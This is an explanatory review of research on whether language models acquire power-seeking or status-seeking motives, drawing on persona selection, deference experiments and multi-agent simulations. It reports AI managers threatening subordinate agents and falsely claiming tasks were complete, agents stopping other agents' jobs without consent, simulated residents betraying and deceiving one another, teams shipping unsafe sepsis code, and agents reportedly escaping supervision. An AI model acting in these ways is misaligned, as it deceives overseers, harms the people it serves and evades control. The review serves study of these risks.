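During pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Predicting what an ambitious courtier will say next is easier for a model that represents ambition in some way. In what Anthropic calls the persona selection model, the resulting language model is like an author who can write a huge range of characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them.

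*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes how later training changes the character. Instruction-tuning narrows the many possible writers to an assistant and fixes some traits, such as helpfulness, more firmly than others, such as honesty. Training by reward can then change the character again, because it strengthens whatever reasoning gets good results.

A human desire for power would therefore affect the assistant's behaviour if the assistant is the kind of character that has it. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes the usual takeover scenarios as ones in which an AI seeks power because power is useful and the attempt might succeed. Taylor argues that persona selection and training by reward could also produce a tendency to seek power that doesn't depend on its usefulness. A model with this tendency might carry out dangerous steps skilfully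 as part of a plan that could never work.

Language models could plausibly take on these motives because a model can copy a power-hungry character without working out whether power would help. Training by reward could strengthen this tendency if seeking control often earned reward, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to collect keys it didn't need. If seeking control earned no reward, the same training would tend to weaken it.

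One argument against this is that a model can represent ambition without acting on it, just as an author can write a convincing tyrant without wanting to rule. Developers also choose which character they train the model to play, and human writing includes many helpful, unassuming people to draw on. If Byrnes is right that approval reward makes people considerate as well as eager for admiration, imitating people may give models restraint along with ambition. Experiments are needed to determine which traits the assistant acquires.

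### Models treat seniors differently

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a classic experiment on how people defer to one another. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, separately rated how positive a film review was. The prompt then described one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee", and showed each the other's rating. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior in 24%.

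When Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, ability mattered more than whether a model had the senior or junior title. The weaker model moved towards its partner's rating in about 78% of trials with either title. The stronger model did so in about 75% of trials as the junior, but in only 37% as the senior. The senior title therefore mattered mainly because it made the stronger model less likely to move towards its partner's rating.

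Deferring to an expert is often sensible because experts are more likely to be right, so a model could produce these results without any social motive. Barkett warns about status-seeking, but neither model had a way to raise its rank.

A superior's rank is a bad reason to agree to a harmful request. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave agents roles from 14 pairs of jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef. One agent then asked the other for something a model ought to refuse. Some requests were fairly mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the other agent complied.

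| Model | Requester ranks lower | Requester ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied more often with a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Agents were also more persuasive when they held the higher rank, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. The direction is consistent, but the size of the effect is uncertain because human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge in only about 80% of a sample of cases, and two comparisons in the paper give different gaps for the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B (3.4 and 1.8 points).

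Instructions can sometimes remove the effect. When the researchers described the effect to GPT-5 and told the model not to show it, GPT-5 complied with 0.3% of requests from superiors and 0.2% of requests from subordinates. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 6.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

Vijjini thinks the models learned these habits from people, and says in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models copy the dynamics of real conversations. According to an interview in PsyPost, a chatbot cast as the boss "starts talking like a boss". The best evidence for this may be the models' use of pronouns. Human leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the people they lead. GPT-4.1 did the same, with words such as "I" and "me" making up 2.3% of its speech in junior roles and 1.7% in senior ones. It is hard to see what a model would gain from this, so imitation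 is a more natural explanation than strategy.

Vijjini and colleagues also compared versions of two models before and after preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. The gap in harmful compliance went from 3.6 to 3.4 points for Mistral 7B and from 1.4 to 0.6 for OLMo 32B, and neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that the effect comes mainly from pre-training and from the conversation itself. However, the earlier versions had already been trained to follow instructions, so the effect could still come from that training.

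### Whether models use rank as a means

*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes tests in which a model had authority over another AI that wouldn't follow instructions. All the non-Anthropic models threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also lied that the task was complete. Anthropic's models made no threats and didn't invent a success. Coercion was high among the non-Anthropic models when the prompt called the two agents manager and subordinate instead of peers, though this wording also made models more likely to suspect a test.

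This looks like dominance used to get a task done, but the model might also be imitating how a manager would typically act in such a scene. To tell which, we need to know whether the behaviour changes with its results. If the model is using threats to get the task done, it should get harsher when the other party resists and ease off when they give in.

A study inspired by the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, found no such pattern. In *For a Human-Centered AI*, Sciascia interviewed the study's lead author, Gian Maria Campedelli, about how agents with unequal power interact. One agent's conduct did not predict the other's antisocial behaviour, which depended mostly on the starting conditions, particularly the personality the researchers had assigned, so the agents seem to have been playing a part. The evidence that models use rank strategically is therefore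 suggestive at best.

### A community whose members value power

Researchers can also give a model the motive and observe how it behaves. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community with three factories and 25 residents run by GPT-4o. Each day, every resident considers its situation, exchanges messages with others and chooses an action. It can secure a place at a factory, explore, add to the population, give resources away, attack someone, merge factories or do nothing.

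Residents use about 1 unit of resources a day, and the simulation removes any that run out. A factory with capacity *C* and *n* workers produces

*C* / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6))),

which the workers share equally. The three capacities add up to 25. If the 25 residents spread out evenly, each factory has about 8.3 workers and runs at 67% of its capacity. The community then produces about 16.7 units a day but needs about 25. Residents start with roughly 8 units each, or 200 in all, so even if they shared everything, their savings would cover the shortfall for only about 24 days.

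Zhang and colleagues took ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, benevolence and tradition. They used prompts to emphasise or remove one value at a time, in some or all of the residents. They then used GPT-5 to count seven kinds of behaviour in the logs: cooperation, betrayal, deception, misinformation, power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy. They adjusted these counts for how many actions the agents took, and correlated them with the values.

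Emphasising power was correlated with more betrayal and more deception (0.87 for each), and removing power with less of both (−0.87 and −0.97). Emphasising tradition was correlated with more cooperation (0.93), but so was emphasising power (0.67). Betrayal and cooperation can increase together because residents can cooperate against someone else. In one message the paper quotes, a resident invites another to join an attack. Emphasising power lowered the score for cooperation minus betrayal from 0.9 to 0.7.

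By one measure, removing the value of power made the community more vulnerable to collapse. The researchers estimated how far the population could fall from its stable level before it tended to collapse. This margin was 19.0 residents when no prompt changed their values, 11.2 when prompts removed power and 5.4 when prompts removed benevolence.

These results show that a model told to value power will act on that value in ways nobody specified, such as betraying and deceiving other residents more often. They don't show that a model picks up the value from human text without a prompt. Residents whose values the researchers did not alter had a score of 0.9, meaning they cooperated much more than they betrayed one another, even though resources were short. This favours the view that today's models take on cooperative norms at least as readily as competitive ones. The coding is less certain because,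 as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-5 may share GPT-4o's assumptions about what counts as deception or power-seeking.

Scarcity probably matters too. The review *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that language-model agents compete when researchers limit their resources or give them conflicting goals. Conflict in such settings is evidence about the setting as well as the model.

### Teams without rivals

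Groups of agents can also behave badly when their members have nothing to compete for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goal. In one task, both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided up the work.

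The instructions contained two targets that no program could meet together. It had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. The lowest possible average was then

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

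The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models weren't always worse in teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

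Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because somebody else could act. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents.

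A team tests a program less often than a lone agent only if each member tests far less often than the lone agent would. Suppose a lone agent tests the program 90% of the time. If nine agents each test it with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)⁹, so the team matches the lone agent when *p* is about 23%. If the team tests less often than that, its members must rarely think that testing is their job.

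On average across the models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of this gap, which fell to 3.9 points once the researchers allowed for those behaviours. This is only an association, and teams that tested their programs may have been more careful in other ways too. But an intervention supports the same explanation. When the manager wrote a shared safety document and made one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, teams became about as safe as single agents. Diffused responsibility explained the gap less clearly on the news task.

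Rivalry is a poor explanation for these results, because the agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain by outdoing one another. The remedy that worked even gave one agent more authority than the rest.

### Agents that serve different people

Rivalry is more plausible when agents work for users who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project. It compared teams of agents, one for each user, to a single coordinator that served everyone.

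In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted jobs done overnight, but the budget couldn't cover them all. Teams whose members could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%.

Some agents did take control of what belonged to others. On average, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents. Nobody had assigned these agents the role of boss, so their behavior is better evidence that models use power as a means than the AI managers' threats are. But episodes with this interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so the interference doesn't explain why teams did badly.

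Inaction explains more of the loss. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with only 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. Teams that spent more on jobs that never finished also tended to score lower. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. Paliskara and colleagues take this as a sign that no agent had been taking responsibility for setting priorities.

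In the clinic, agents had to find urgent patients an appointment in time and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5 teams did both in 70.5% of cases, and the coordinator in 84.3%. Many agents offered a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call, the teams succeeded in 95.3% of cases. The patients' interests conflicted just as much as before, so the conflict can't explain the teams' lower success rate earlier.

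The group orders and bookings are harder to interpret. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, an agent overrode one user's request, for example by removing an item from a shared order. Often the agent hadn't seen the request. Someone had sent it to the agent that completed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had it in view in only 47% to 67%. The researchers then reran failed episodes and made agents read their messages before completing an order. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the change. Yet overrides persisted even when written rules forbade them, so some agents may have been favouring their own users.

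Diffused responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results and much of the loss in the budget scenarios better than rivalry does. It fits the bookings less well, because agents there acted too soon rather than too little. Agents could not win a higher rank in either study, so neither study can show whether models want one.

### Societies where agents could seek rank

Other simulations do give agents a chance to gain social standing, but their designers often supply the motive. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), each agent is told in its prompt that it is "a strategic social agent", given a list of its allies and adversaries, and asked which agents it will target. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider (2025) rewarded agents for social interaction and self-presentation, among other things, and they formed stable ties. If a hierarchy or a friendship forms in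 such a simulation, we can't infer that the model would have sought it without the prompt or the rewards.

*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) gives its agents invented human personalities. The agents shop for food, gadgets, clothing and accessories, then go on "first dates" where others can see what they own. When the researchers removed this social interaction and kept everything else the same, the agents bought status goods at a significantly lower rate.

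The agents were evidently buying these goods partly for an audience. But status always depends on an audience, so an agent would buy less without one whether it wanted admiration for its own sake or only wanted a second date. A better comparison would keep the audience but make its opinion of no practical use to the agent. The personalities are also a problem, because a model that plays a person well should appear to want what that person wants.

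*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) provides some evidence that language models can show a motive their prompt didn't supply. It uses a puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. The prompt mentioned the bar but didn't say the agents wanted to go there, and most of them went toward it anyway. The researchers attribute this to cultural knowledge from pre-training. If they are right, imitation can produce a social motive, though wanting company is different from wanting status. The study also used only one model and a few trials.

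Short simulations might also miss motives that take time to appear. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) looks instead at Chirper.ai, a social network where language-model agents keep memories and interact freely over long periods.

In the summer of 2026, groups of agents at OpenAI escaped supervision and formed societies that nobody had designed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that they pressured one another and "anointed leaders", but also sacrificed themselves for others. This second-hand summary doesn't establish why they did any of these things. A group may choose a leader because it needs coordination, even if none of its members wants the position. The self-sacrifice is hard to reconcile with the idea that each agent cared most about its own rank.
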